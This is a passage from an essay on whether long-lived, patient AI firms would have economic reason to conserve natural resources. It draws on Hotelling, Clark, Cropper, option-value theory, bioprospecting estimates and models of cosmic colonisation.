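The second problem arises if some agents have values that make them better competitors. Christiano's argument for optimism assumed that values don't affect how well agents compete, since agents with very different goals all have reason to gather resources first. But "locust-like" agents, in Carlsmith's phrase, want only to grow and consume as fast as possible. They might burn a whole galaxy on reaching it to travel 1% faster to the next. Agents with other plans would hate to do this. They also can't bargain with the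 locusts for a slower race, because the locusts have no other goal that a slower race would serve.

A patient owner could be at the same disadvantage on Earth if restraint slowed its growth. Carlsmith also worries that selection could create locusts gradually, as agents that once sought growth for some purpose come to value it for its own sake. He concludes that the best futures would probably need limits on this kind of competition, but such limits frighten him because they could lead to tyranny or stagnation. He doesn't assume that a world of locusts would be worthless, because they would have to be highly intelligent to build spaceships, and consciousness might come with intelligence.

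### Would the hasty really win?

Carl Shulman argued in 2012 that locusts would have almost no advantage. *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, an essay on which values spread through space, summarises his argument. Agents who want to create rich and happy lives can colonise first, almost as fast as the locusts, and pursue that aim afterwards. An instruction to do so would add very little to what a probe must carry. If it slowed the probe by one part in a trillion, the probe would be only a hundredth of a light-year behind after ten billion light-years.

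Selection would also have limited time to work. The expansion of the universe puts distant galaxies permanently out of reach, so the race must end and may involve few generations. Machines can use error-correcting codes to copy their goals far more exactly than organisms copy genes, so selection would have few new variants to act on. According to the essay, Shulman's argument is thought-provoking but open to attack, and much depends on which values are competing.

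These points weaken both the case for patience and the case for haste. If there are few generations and every copy is exact, the initial mix of goals matters more than later competition. Shulman's strategy also protects the colonists' goals better than it protects particular places. An agent that planned to care for nature after the race might destroy much of it during the race.

*Space races* (Sandberg 2018) gives a more physical reason for optimism about waste. Sandberg's colonists can travel directly between galaxies, so they need far fewer stops than Hanson's. Beyond a certain speed, collisions with dust and other hazards limit the value of extra fuel. Sandberg concludes that the resources needed for speed would be very small compared with the resources the colonists could reach.

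Waiting can even win the race. A ship that leaves after a delay of d years will still arrive first if

L/v₁ − L/v₂ > d,

where L is the distance in light-years, v₁ is the speed of the earlier ship and v₂ is that of the later one, both as fractions of the speed of light. For ships that travel close to the speed of light over a billion light-years, an increase in speed of one part in a billion is worth a year's wait.

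In another of Sandberg's examples, one group sends a ship at 83% of the speed of light to a destination 200 light-years away, and it arrives after 240 years. A poorer group could manage only 55%, but if it first spends between seven and forty years gathering resources from nearby stars, it can arrive after 214 years. This is a limited kind of patience, and it works because the group uses up the resources around it before it leaves.

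Sandberg's model doesn't show that a race would be harmless. Once rivals have all reached the speed limit, they may launch huge numbers of probes as a gamble. He warns that colonists could cause major waste if they lose contact before agreeing on good rules. He also assumes that nobody can profitably seize a claimed resource, because its owner could destroy it first.

A commenter on Carlsmith's talk was also confident in defence, putting the chance that defenders would have the advantage in space at about 80% and expecting unrestrained locusts to reduce the future's value by only about 20%. Carlsmith says he often meets people who are sure defenders would have the advantage, and their certainty surprises him. He is more hopeful about coordination, which he thinks could prevent many of the races nobody wants, though it would not stop the locusts.

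If defenders have the advantage, owners can safely wait once they have claimed something, so patience becomes valuable again. But strong defence also makes it more valuable to claim things quickly, because whoever arrives first can keep them. People and governments have already claimed nearly all of the Earth's land, but nobody owns the high seas or the atmosphere. Patient AI firms that looked after their own forests could therefore still overfish the seas and pollute the air.

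## When a patient owner keeps a natural resource and when it sells

Suppose one AI firm owns a copper mine, a forest and a bay full of fish. Nobody else can take or use them, the firm expects to last for centuries, and its ρ is zero. Whether it keeps or sells them will depend largely on how much it could earn by selling them and investing the money, although premise 3 of the conservation argument implies that it should look after all three.

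### Hotelling's rule for a mine

In 1931 the American economist Harold Hotelling asked when the owner of a mineral deposit should extract the mineral and when the owner should wait. According to *Biological Conservation and Economic Theory* (Perrings and Kinzig, 2018), he saw the conservation movement as a response to the belief that people undervalued natural resources and so overused them. He wanted to calculate what those resources would be worth if society used them well.

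Copper in the ground doesn't grow or pay a dividend. Its owner gains by waiting only if the net price, meaning the price after extraction costs, goes up. If the net price rises by 2% a year and other investments return 5%, the owner does better to dig now and invest the proceeds. If it rises by 8%, the copper is the better investment. The owner is indifferent when

yearly percentage rise in net price = r.

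If owners all expect the price to rise more slowly than r, they hurry to sell, and today's price falls until the expected rise from that lower price matches r. Some copper therefore stays in the ground as long as people will badly need it later. This is why the private owners in Borissov and Pakhnin's model, where production always needs oil, kept some of theirs for later. A good substitute for oil would limit how high its price could rise and remove much of the reason to wait.

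### Clark's rule for a living stock

Trees and fish can also increase in quantity. Perrings and Kinzig show that the condition then becomes

growth of the stock + rise in price = r,

with each term as a percentage per year. An owner needs little or no rise in price to keep a species that grows fast, but a large one to keep a species that grows slowly.

The owner of a fishery must also decide how many fish to keep. In two 1973 papers, the mathematician Colin Clark showed that under some conditions a rational sole owner would fish its own stock to the brink of extinction. This contradicted a 1962 study of Pacific halibut, in which James Crutchfield and Arnold Zellner concluded that a sole owner, however high its discount rate, would never reduce a stock below the size that gives the largest lasting catch. Munro and Sumaila (2015), in *On the Contributions of Colin Clark to Fisheries Economics*,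 describe fishing a stock to near extinction as "the ultimate in asset stripping". They recall that Clark's papers caused a sensation, but that economists tended to regard the result as a curiosity with little bearing on real fisheries.

Let x be the stock as a share of its unfished size, and let a be the yearly growth rate of a very small population with plenty of room. In the simplest model the stock grows each year by

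a × x × (1 − x).

One more fish left in the sea therefore adds a(1 − 2x) fish to next year's growth. Suppose that the price of fish is constant and that catching one costs the same whether fish are plentiful or scarce. The owner then keeps adding to the stock until a(1 − 2x) equals r, which gives

x = ½ × (1 − r/a).

| Return elsewhere, r | Share kept of a slow-growing stock (a = 5%) | Share kept of a fast-growing stock (a = 50%) |
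|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 1% | 40% | 49% |
| 3% | 20% | 47% |
| 10% | none | 40% |
| 30% | none | 20% |

Even when money earns nothing elsewhere, the owner removes half the fish, because the largest sustainable catch comes from a stock half the size the sea can support. If the return on money elsewhere, r, exceeds the fish's maximum growth rate, a, the owner keeps no fish.

In most fisheries the last fish cost more to find than the first, so a larger stock also saves the owner money. Clark's full rule adds this saving to the extra growth and compares the total with r, so extinction may not be profitable when r is only slightly above a. His stricter condition is that the last fish can still be sold for more than it costs to catch and that r is more than twice a. He thought blue whales might meet this condition because they breed very slowly. As Perrings and Kinzig note, he assumed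 that the price of whales would not rise enough to make up for their slow breeding, and in his analysis the hunt stopped only because whales became more expensive to find.

In the simplest model, the owner also moves the stock to the target as fast as possible. If the stock is above the target, the owner fishes at full capacity until it falls to that level. If the stock is below the target, the owner closes the fishery until it recovers. A fall in r can therefore lead an owner to restore a fishery, provided that some fish are left. If a is 5%, a stock at 1% of its unfished size needs about 84 years without fishing to get back to 40%.

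### Why the owner's own patience drops out

These rules compare the resource's return with r, and none of them includes ρ. The economist Irving Fisher explained why in the early twentieth century, in what is now called Fisher's separation result. An owner that can freely borrow, lend and sell can decide how to manage its wealth separately from when to spend it. It should first make itself as rich as possible, valuing future income at the market interest rate. It can then spend the money early or late, depending on how patient it is.

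Take a stand of timber that would fetch 100 today and grows by 3% a year, with no change in the price of wood. After 20 years it is worth 181. The owner could instead fell it now and invest the 100:

| Return elsewhere | Timber after 20 years | Proceeds of felling now, after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 181 | 3,834 |
| 5% | 181 | 265 |
| 3% | 181 | 181 |
| 1% | 181 | 122 |

At a 20% return, an owner with no time preference fells the trees because it does not discount the 3,834. An impatient owner also fells them, but spends the money sooner. At 1%, the patient owner leaves the trees standing, and so does a sensible impatient owner. The standing timber is worth 148 today to a buyer who can earn only 1% elsewhere, so the impatient owner can sell it uncut or borrow against it instead of selling logs for 100.

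Patience matters again if the owner can't use capital markets. A poor farmer who can't borrow may cut down young trees even when interest rates are low. An AI firm whose charter barred it from owning anything but forests couldn't move its money into better investments, so if it were patient it would let the trees grow. But it would also miss the high returns by which patient owners come to dominate, so selection would not favour it.

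The result also applies only to owners who value the forest purely for money. A firm that enjoys having the forest can count that enjoyment as a yearly dividend. When the return elsewhere is 20%, keeping timber worth 100 costs the firm 17 in the first year, which is the 20 of lost return minus the 3 of growth. The firm would therefore need to value the living forest at 17 or more a year to keep it. When the return elsewhere is 1%, keeping the trees is profitable even without the enjoyment.

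Replacement risk has less effect here than in the shared fishery. If the firm would lose both its forest and its investments in a shutdown, the risk is no reason to prefer one to the other. If a government might seize forests but not bank accounts, the forest has to grow faster to be worth keeping. A 5% yearly chance of seizure raises the required growth rate by about five percentage points.

### If returns stay high for fifty years

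Full automation might keep returns at 20% or 30% for a long time, for the reasons given in the discussion of Ramsey's economy. In those years, patient owners would gain a growing share of wealth by putting it wherever it grew fastest. Old forests, whales and slow-growing fish would rarely match those returns, so the same owners would sell them and keep only the wild stocks that multiply quickly.

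Timing is a problem for the conservation argument. A patient saver may need a century or more to gain a large share of the wealth, but a forest that grows at 3% is worth felling in the first year. By the time returns fell to 1% and patient owners became willing to keep slow-growing resources, few might be left.

A firm that foresaw this might keep its forest to sell at a high price later. Suppose that returns stay at 20% for 50 years and then drop to 1%. Timber worth 100 now would grow into timber worth about 440 at today's prices, while 100 invested elsewhere would become about 910,000. The price of standing forest would have to rise about 2,100-fold for waiting to match the other investment. Such a rise is conceivable, because the owners of that time would be enormously richer and nobody could make more ancient forest for them. If enough firms expected it, some would keep forests as a speculation.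 But they would keep only what they expected buyers to pay for, which may never include beetle species that nobody has named.

### When the last animals are hard to catch

Clark's result alarmed people because it seemed to imply extinction for any species that grows more slowly than invested money. Vernon Smith reached a similar conclusion in 1977. Sinn (1982), in *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction*, replied that Smith's conclusion followed from an odd assumption about fishing. In Smith's model, with a given stock of fish, each additional fisherman catches less than the one before, so the first few can always make a profit, however few fish remain. Sinn saw little reason to assume this drop in catch unless boats get in one another's way. He assumed instead that the catch per fisherman depends only on how many fish there are.

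If that is the only change to Smith's model, extinction is never profitable. For example, if the catch per fisherman is proportional to the stock, and catching a fish in a full sea costs 5% of its price, the cost equals the price once the stock falls to 5% of its full level. The owner then stops fishing, whatever the interest rate. This protection is weak because it saves only a remnant, which shrinks with each improvement in harvesting. If robots cut the cost of fishing tenfold, the owner would stop at 0.5%.

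Sinn also conceded two exceptions. Peruvian anchovies gather in shoals, so fishermen may keep making good catches until none are left. A species may also have a minimum viable population, a size below which deaths outnumber births. If it needs 10% of its original numbers to survive and fishing stays profitable down to 5%, it will die out even though nobody catches the last fish.

The dispute resumed in 2007, when Grafton and colleagues argued in *Science* that in real fisheries the most profitable stock is larger than the one that gives the largest sustainable catch, even at high discount rates, so owners would have no reason to cause extinctions. In the exchange that followed, which Munro and Sumaila describe, Clark worked out when driving a stock to extinction can be profitable. Suppose that a 1% increase in fishing effort raises the catch by m% and a 1% increase in the stock raises it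 by n%. If m + n is greater than 1, extinction never pays, at any discount rate. If the sum is 1 or less, it pays at some combination of prices, costs and discount rates, provided that there is no minimum viable population.

The sum is above 1 for Sinn's fishermen and exactly 1 for Smith's. Grafton and colleagues estimated that it was also exactly 1 in one fishery they had studied, so their own figures for that fishery do not rule out extinction.

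An owner may also conserve a stock because a larger one makes each year's harvest more profitable. *On Conservation of Renewable Resources with Stock-Dependent Return and Nonconcave Production* (Olson and Roy, 1996) proves that if this effect is strong enough, an owner will conserve a species even when the owner's discount rate exceeds the species' growth rate at every stock size. In the paper's numerical example, an extra unit of stock yields at most 37% a year in extra growth. At a discount rate of 10%, the owner never destroys the stock, and if it starts small, the owner stops harvesting until it recovers. At 45%, the owner wipes out a small stock but keeps a larger one.

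At 47%, the owner wipes out both small and large stocks and keeps only those in between. In this example, having a large stock today makes it less worthwhile to invest in tomorrow's. The owner of a large stock would therefore harvest so much that the remainder would be too small to be worth keeping, so it takes everything at once. Olson and Roy conclude that extinction may be less of a danger under good management than economists had thought, but their example also shows that a large stock doesn't guarantee a species' survival.

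### A herd that is already small

In *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, Cropper (1988) proves that if a species has a minimum viable population, extinction is the most profitable plan for any stock close enough to that minimum, at any discount rate, however low. The only other requirement is that the owner can still harvest some animals at a profit once the stock is below the minimum. Just above the minimum, a population grows so slowly that the owner would wait a very long time for a worthwhile harvest.

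Whether a patient owner keeps a herd or sells it can depend on how many animals it starts with. For example, a species might need 1,000 animals to survive, on land that can hold 100,000. Animals above the first thousand multiply at up to 5% a year, and the owner can earn 3% a year on other investments. If the owner starts with 20,800 animals, it can take about 790 a year forever. At 3%, that income is worth as much as 26,400 animals today, so the owner keeps the herd. If it starts with 1,010, the herd needs about 156 years to reach 20,800, even without hunting. The same income is then worth only about 240 animals today, so the owner does better by selling all 1,010 now.

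With returns of 1%, the second owner would wait, because the chance of a large herd later would be worth about 20,000 animals today. Cropper's theorem still applies at that rate, but the owner would sell only if the herd were within a tiny fraction of one animal of the minimum. So low returns are a better safeguard in practice than one would expect from the theorem.

When a species has no minimum viable population, Cropper finds that extinction can be profitable only if the discount rate exceeds the species' growth potential, and even then a large enough stock may be safe. In both cases a small stock is in more danger, and Cropper points out that stocks may be small because of earlier open-access harvesting. A firm that bought a fishery after such harvesting might profit most by fishing the remaining stock to extinction.

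### When a lower return speeds up depletion

A fall in returns can help nature, but it can also do harm, because mines, sawmills and roads are investments that become cheaper to finance when returns are low.

Suppose that opening a copper seam costs 1,000 and brings in 50 a year for a very long time. If the owner could earn 10% elsewhere, the 1,000 would bring in 100 a year, so it leaves the seam alone. At 1%, the money would earn only 10 a year elsewhere, so the owner starts to dig. Farzin (1984), in *The Effect of the Discount Rate on Depletion of Exhaustible Resources*, shows that a lower discount rate therefore does not always slow depletion. The result depends on the size of the deposit and on how much capital is needed to extract the resource and to produce a substitute. The substitute matters because a lower rate may make it cheaper to produce, which gives owners less reason to save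 the resource for later. Farzin proves that there are always at least two ranges of deposit size in which the usual belief, that a lower rate slows depletion, is wrong.

A higher discount rate gives mine owners more reason to extract early, but it also raises the cost of equipment, which discourages extraction. Stollery (1990), in *The discount rate and resource extraction*, simulated the copper and bituminous coal industries and found that the two effects roughly cancelled at the discount rates he estimated for those industries. Patience would therefore make little difference to how quickly the owners of such mines extract.

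Logging usually needs less equipment than mining, but the use of the proceeds matters more. Price (1991), in *Do High Discount Rates Destroy Tropical Forests*, notes that at a lower discount rate the money from logging is worth more if it is invested, as with the patient firm selling trees in the first section. Price adds that the long-term costs of logging may deserve the same extra weight, and that in practice nobody may reinvest the revenue. The second caveat applies to a government that spends its timber income on salaries, but not to an AI firm that reinvests everything, the kind of firm that selection favours.

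Bulte and van Soest (1996), in *A Note on High Discount Rates and Depletion of Primary Forests*, give an example in which a less patient company is slower to log untouched forest. The company has a contract to clear a tropical forest within a fixed period. Logging the untouched forest selectively gives it valuable timber at once and opens the canopy, so that younger trees grow and can be sold later. A higher discount rate makes the company want the first timber sooner, but it also lowers the value of the second crop, which reduces the reward for opening up new areas. In simulations of a 50-year contract, raising the discount rate within a certain range postpones the loss of the untouched forest. It does not prevent the loss, because the contract requires the company to clear everything by the end.

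### Losing a species by changing the land

Most reasoning about fish assumes that the sea has no other use. On land, a species can disappear without anyone hunting it, because its habitat earns more when used for something else. Swanson (1994), in *The Economics of Extinction Revisited and Revised*, treats extinction in general as the conversion of one asset into another. As countries develop, they choose which assets to hold and keep the resources that are valuable and grow fast. The others decline through deliberate depletion, neglect or loss of biodiversity.

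With land, unlike timber, a fall in r need not narrow the relative gap in value between conservation and development. If a wetland brings its owner 50 a year for ever and the same land under solar panels would bring 500 a year for ever, the solar farm is worth ten times as much at every interest rate.

A fall in r can save a slow-growing forest from logging, but it can also lead an owner to drain the wetland. Suppose that draining the wetland and building the solar farm costs 5,000. The owner then gains 450 a year, which is worth 2,250 at a return of 20% and 45,000 at 1%. The owner therefore leaves the wetland alone at 20% and drains it once r falls below 9%.

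If the wetland's yield grew by 1% a year and the solar farm's stayed constant, keeping the wetland would become the better choice only once r fell to about 1.1%. A patient owner also has more reason to leave the forest standing if cleared land produces its best crops in the first few years and then wears out. In the model of clearing for agriculture in *Deforestation and the Real Exchange Rate* (Arcand, Guillaumont and Guillaumont Jeanneney, 2005), lower discount rates and stronger institutions both reduce deforestation.

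These examples take r as given, but when a whole economy becomes more patient, it also accumulates more capital. According to *Discounting, ethics, and options for maintaining biodiversity and ecosystem integrity*, a high discount rate in a particular project generally harms ecosystems in the long run, but a low rate for the entire economy might favour more investment and growth.

Rowthorn and Brown (1999), in *When a High Discount Rate Encourages Biodiversity*, study this wider effect in a growth model in which people value both goods and species, and the number of species depends on how much land stays wild. The result depends mainly on how readily people accept more goods in place of species, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. An economy with a high discount rate preserves more land than a patient one if this elasticity is above 1, and may do so even if it is below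 1, depending on technology.

Suppose that patience makes an economy 30% richer and that land in production earns 30% more as a result. If the elasticity of substitution between wild species and other goods is 2, people will pay only about 14% more to keep a given species, so some wild land is converted to production. If it is 0.5, they will pay about 69% more, and the wild area grows. In this case, a patient economy keeps more land wild only if its owners consider other goods a poor substitute for wild species. Whether AI firms would think so depends on what they want from the Earth.

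Hunting and habitat loss can also reinforce each other. Taylor and Weder (2023), in *On the Economics of Extinction and Mass Extinctions*, recount the destruction of the North American buffalo. Farms and subsistence hunting had already cut the herds from 25–30 million to 10–15 million by 1865, and the railway and the wagon trails had split their range in two. In 1871, tanners learned to make good leather from buffalo hides. Hunters then killed nearly all the rest in little more than ten years, and an expedition in 1888 found perhaps a hundred.

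Anyone with a rifle could join that hunt, so the episode is weak evidence about patient owners. Taylor and Weder also assume open access. In their model, the slowest-growing species die out first when a shared demand moves from one species to the next or when habitats gradually shrink. A secure owner facing high returns would also sell off its slowest-growing stocks first. But as a species becomes rare and its price rises, hunters with open access have more reason to kill what is left, while a secure owner that expects the price to keep rising has a reason to wait.

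Their measure of vulnerability is also useful for owned land. The measure, v, is the minimum viable population divided by the largest population the habitat can hold. The species' maximum percentage growth rate is proportional to (1 − v)²/v. If a road cuts a habitat into two equal, isolated halves, v doubles in each half, because each population still needs the same minimum number of animals. A rise in v from 0.1 to 0.2 reduces the maximum growth rate by about 60%, for instance from 8% a year to a little over 3%. If the price of the animals stays constant and they cost little to catch, an owner that can earn 5% elsewhere would keep the undivided herd but sell off both halves once the road is built.

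## Which parts of the Earth a long-lived AI firm would have reason to keep

The owners in the last section all had a use for their fish, timber or herds. Most species have no price and no known use, and many that people use would be worthless to a machine. Premise 4 of the conservation argument, that the living environment has lasting value to its owners, therefore has to be assessed separately for each part of nature.

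### Zero at every discount rate

Let b₀ be the benefit an owner gets from a living system this year, b₁ the benefit next year, and so on. Benefit here means anything the owner cares about, including the mere existence of the thing. The system's present value is

PV = b₀ + βb₁ + β²b₂ + …

As with the river in the first section, patience gives a firm no reason to keep something that never benefits it. Patience affects only the discount factor β, and if every benefit b is zero, the sum is zero whether β is 0.5 or 0.9999.

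If a part of nature does a firm more harm than good, a long view gives the firm more reason to get rid of it. Suppose beavers keep flooding a data centre's cables, which costs the owner 1 a year. When returns are 5%, the owner can justify paying up to 20 to remove the beavers for good. In an economy of very patient savers, where returns had fallen to 0.1%, it could justify paying up to 1,000.

An owner needs no patience to protect something it already enjoys. If a firm values a living reef at 30 a year and could rent out the bay for 20, it is better off keeping the reef each year, even if it discounts the future at 50% a year. But an impatient firm might still sell the bay outright for a large enough sum today, and it wouldn't replant corals that take thirty years to grow.

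### What machines need from the planet

The table lists what an AI firm might want from the Earth.

| Part of the Earth | Use to machines | Possible replacements | Would a sample or scan do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minerals | Chips, wires, motors | Recycling, poorer ores, asteroids | No, but the metal needn't come with anything living |
| Land | Space for solar panels and computers | Deserts, open sea, orbit | No, and wild land takes up the same space |
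| Cooling water and cool air | Carrying heat away | Sealed cooling systems, reflectors that shade the planet | No, but lifeless water works |
| Oxygen | Very little | Tanks, for people and processes that need it | No, but the existing stock would last |
| Soil | Little, unless the firm sells food or timber | Greenhouses, factory-made food | A sample saves the microbes but not the harvest |
| Stable climate | Fewer floods and storms | Carbon capture, reflectors, stronger buildings | No, but a plantation also stores carbon |
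| Species | Information and designs | Computer models, laboratory chemistry | For much of the information, yes |

Several of these needs conflict with wild nature. A forest above a copper deposit is in the way of a mine. Forests also use sunlight much less efficiently than solar panels. A productive forest stores about half a watt per square metre in new wood and leaves, while panels on the same ground could supply around 40 watts.

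A river cools a data centre just as well without fish, and better without mussels, which clog intake pipes. Trees upstream help by keeping silt out of the water and evening out its flow, but a reservoir and filters could do the same job.

Machines have little need for oxygen, which rusts metal and feeds fires. Even an owner that needed oxygen could do without living forests to supply it for a very long time. If photosynthesis stopped, the decay of the world's plants and soils would use up less than 1% of the oxygen in the air, and rocks would take millions of years to absorb the rest.

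The best argument for keeping living things is Lovelock's claim that machines would at first need them to keep the planet cool. Plants and plankton work over the whole globe and repair themselves, and nobody has built anything comparable. Mixtures of species also tend to withstand drought and disease better than a single crop, and a patient owner would value that reliability. But this is only a reason to keep enough plants and plankton to cool the planet, not to keep animals such as tree frogs. The atmosphere is also a common-pool resource, so any one firm would get only a small part of the climate benefit from its own forests.

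### What an untested species is worth

Species could matter to an AI firm as sources of information. Organisms have evolved a huge variety of chemicals for fighting infection or catching prey. *Biodiversity Prospecting* (1997), an article in *Resources* by the economist R. David Simpson, reports that nearly a quarter of American prescription medicines contain ingredients derived from plants. Nothing could replace biodiversity as a whole in the search for useful chemicals, but Simpson argues that when an owner is deciding about one hectare, the few extra species on it add almost nothing. If useful chemicals are common, many other species will contain them too, and if they are very rare, the extra species probably have none.

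Simpson, Sedjo and Reid (1996), in *Valuing Biodiversity for Use in Pharmaceutical Research*, turned this into a formula. One more species is worth

v = (pR − c)(1 − p)^N

to a single search for a drug, where p is the chance that any given species succeeds, R is the revenue from a success, c is the cost of a test and N is the number of other species. The first bracket is the expected profit from testing the extra species, and the rest is the chance that all the others fail. With their figures (p of 0.000012, R of $450 million, c of $3,600 and N of 250,000), the expected profit is $1,800 and the chance that the search gets that far is 5%, so v is about $90. A tenfold rise in p makes v practically zero, because another species is almost certain to succeed first. If p falls by a third, the test no longer pays for itself. AI might make testing free, but that would only triple v.

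Simpson and colleagues assumed about ten bioprospecting searches a year, continued forever, and calculated a value of at most $21 a hectare in the richest habitats. Rausser and Small later arrived at $9,177, and credited the difference to scientific knowledge that lets researchers test the most promising species first. In *Search, bioprospecting, and biodiversity conservation*, Costello and Ward (2007) reran Rausser and Small's model with the species in random order and still got $8,836, so nearly all of the gap came from other inputs, which neither side had defended. Using figures from the scientific literature and laboratories, Costello and Ward valued the richest land at $1.23 a hectare on average, or $14 if researchers know which species to test first.

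The $21 is a present value calculated at a discount rate of 10%, so it amounts to about $2 a year. As with the wetland in the last section, a more patient firm would use a lower rate, but that income would still be worth less than the rent from a solar farm.

The value rises as species disappear. Costello and Ward estimate that it would average $700 a hectare if only 62,500 plant species were left. An owner guided by this incentive would start protecting habitats after a mass extinction. Simpson argued similarly in the Breakthrough Institute's *The Trouble with Ecosystem Services* that if the supply of genetic material has no practical limit, each piece must be cheap.

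These are values for drugs sold to human patients. An AI firm might want other things from organisms, such as new enzymes and materials, but it could get many of them from stored DNA sequences. Sequences for ten million species, at a billion letters each, would take up about 2.5 petabytes, which fits on fewer than a hundred large hard drives. They would leave out whatever DNA doesn't determine, such as the songs whales learn from one another, and nobody can yet grow a whale from a stored sequence. Living populations also keep producing new variants. A curious firm might therefore want to keep some wild places to study, though probably not all of them.

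### Can other things replace nature?

The question of which parts of the Earth to keep is a version of an old dispute in economics, which *Weak versus strong sustainability* (Neumayer, 2013) describes. Supporters of weak sustainability think that other forms of capital can replace natural capital, such as forests, fisheries and clean air. They would say that a country that drains a marsh and builds a water-treatment plant of greater value has left its descendants no worse off. Supporters of strong sustainability think that nothing can replace natural capital, so each generation must preserve it separately from other capital.

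Both sides of the debate over weak and strong sustainability usually have human descendants in mind. Strong sustainability is plausible for people because they can't eat machinery or breathe nitrogen, so some parts of nature are irreplaceable for them. Far fewer things are irreplaceable for machines, and there may be no living things among them. An AI firm could follow the rule of weak sustainability, which requires only that total capital never fall, and still leave a planet where no animal could live.

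An AI firm that serves people would have reason to keep soil and forests for as long as its customers want food, fresh air and somewhere to walk, and can pay for them. This would not protect everything. Owe and Baum point out in *The Ethics of Sustainability for Artificial Intelligence* that some species could die out with little effect on human welfare.

### Keeping options open

A patient owner has a stronger reason to keep wild nature if it doesn't know what will turn out to be useful. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that postponing an irreversible development can be worthwhile even when it looks profitable on average.

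A hypothetical firm can drain a wetland now or decide later. If it drains now, it gets 20 at once and 120 later. If it waits, it gets nothing at first but then learns what the living wetland is worth. There is a one-in-ten chance that the wetland is worth 1,000, perhaps because of some unusual microbe, and otherwise it is worth zero.

On average the living wetland will be worth 100, which is less than 120. A firm that looks only at averages therefore expects to drain the wetland sooner or later, and drains it now to get the extra 20. But a firm that waits for the answer can keep the wetland if it is valuable and drain it if it isn't. Its expected benefit is then

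0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 120 = 208.

The difference between 208 and 120 is 88, and economists call this the option value (or quasi-option value). In general it is

E[max(keep, drain)] − max(E[keep], E[drain]),

where E is an average over everything that might turn out to be true. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows that this is never negative and that it doesn't depend on any dislike of risk.

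Patience matters here because the 20 comes now and the 88 later. The firm should wait if 88β is more than 20, where β is the discount factor for the whole delay. If the answer takes 30 years, that requires a discount rate below about 5% a year. If it takes 300 years, the rate must be below about 0.5%. *What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) gives a similar example, in which a project costs 1 and pays either 4 or nothing, with equal chances. An investor who can learn the payoff by waiting one period should wait only if β is above two thirds.

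Option value can make a patient owner leave a wetland alone when an impatient one would drain it. But a firm that values the wetland only for money would discount future gains at the rate it could earn on other investments, as it would with timber. At a 20% return, a gain of 88 in thirty years is worth about 0.4 today. The argument for keeping the wetland would therefore be weakest during a long boom, when returns are high.

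The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists three conditions for option value: the future is uncertain, the action is irreversible, and more information is expected. AI might weaken all three. A firm that studied the wetland thoroughly for five years and found nothing useful would have no option left to preserve. If the firm could rebuild the wetland from stored DNA, draining it would no longer be irreversible, although nobody is close to being able to restore a whole ecosystem. A wetland that could never benefit its owner, whatever the owner discovered, also has no option value.

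When the only way to learn is to develop, the prospect of learning strengthens the case for some development. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, give the example of oil off the Californian coast, where a company has to drill to find out how much there is. They think environmental questions are usually different, because a biologist can test plants for medical uses without clearing the forest. They also quote Arrow and Fisher's reminder that an irreversible action may still be worth taking, since its benefits may outweigh the loss from being unable to undo it.

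An owner may also be unsure what it will want in the future. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) reports that uncertainty about future preferences can be a powerful motive for conservation, and that under certain conditions it has the same effect as a lower discount rate. This motive might apply to an AI firm that expects its values to change with more thought or with its next model. But the firm would need to care whether its later self got what it wanted, and to think it might come to value living things.

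Even where option value gives the firm a reason to preserve nature, it may justify keeping only part of it. If the firm can learn what it needs from one of a hundred similar bogs, it has little reason to keep the other ninety-nine.

### An owner that plans for a trillion years

Extreme patience might seem safer, since its owner would be in no hurry. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, worked out what an advanced civilisation might do if it wanted to carry out as much computation as possible and didn't mind when. They were trying to explain why astronomers see no aliens. Their suggestion, the aestivation hypothesis, is that the aliens are asleep until the universe gets colder. (To aestivate is to sleep through a hot season.)

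Their argument rests on a law of physics called Landauer's limit. To erase one bit of information, a computer must give off energy of at least

E = kT ln 2,

where T is the temperature of the surroundings and k is a constant. Computers can avoid many erasures but not all of them, because they have to correct errors. Space is now at about 3 degrees above absolute zero, and as the universe expands over the next 1.4 trillion years its temperature will fall by a factor of about 10^30. A given store of energy would then pay for about 10^30 times as many erasures. On these figures, the mass of the Earth alone, converted into energy, could eventually power more computation than the whole observable universe could today.

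Sandberg and colleagues expect such civilisations to discount the future very little, partly because only patient ones would finish projects that last millions of years. A civilisation that could switch itself off might not need patience, because it would not experience the wait.

For such an agent, the Earth is a store of matter. If the agent can turn any matter into energy, it would lose little by letting the Sun shine, since Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a typical star loses only about 0.07% of its mass as light over its lifetime. The sunlight that reaches the Earth carries away about two kilograms of the Sun's mass each second. Over the next billion years, that adds up to a hundred-millionth of the Earth's own mass, so the agent would have far more to gain from the planet itself than from its sunlight.

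If a long-lived AI firm could release energy only by fusing hydrogen, sunshine would be a serious waste of fuel. The firm might then want to take the Sun apart and store the hydrogen, and the Earth would freeze. But it wouldn't need to rush, because the Sun uses only a little over a hundred-millionth of its hydrogen in a thousand years. If the firm had even a slight suspicion that life on Earth might prove useful, it could study that life for a very long time before deciding.

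Under the hypothesis, life on Earth could survive. The sleepers leave most stars shining, because the loss isn't worth preventing, and they sleep for much longer than the Earth will remain habitable. If they had no early use for the Earth's matter, life here might run its natural course before they woke. But they would gather raw materials before sleeping and leave machines to stop anyone from using up the rest.

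Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argued that a civilisation would gain nothing by sleeping before it had taken control of all the matter within reach and used up the temperature differences in it. Sandberg and colleagues had assumed that a computer's waste heat must end up in the background radiation of space. But the universe is full of objects at different temperatures, and a civilisation could erase bits by evening out those differences. Each bit of order it used up would erase one bit of error, whether it did so today or in a trillion years.

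The correction by Bennett and colleagues implies that a civilisation would have an extra reason to seize as much matter as possible, including the Earth's. Even cold, inert matter could be used to build containers that trap some of the background radiation while it is still relatively warm, before space cools further. They add that the same reasoning applies to any activity that uses up order, including art on the scale of galaxies. They hope that such a civilisation would spare a few stars as a public art project, but it would have to value stars as well as be patient.

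### Would an AI want to keep nature anyway?

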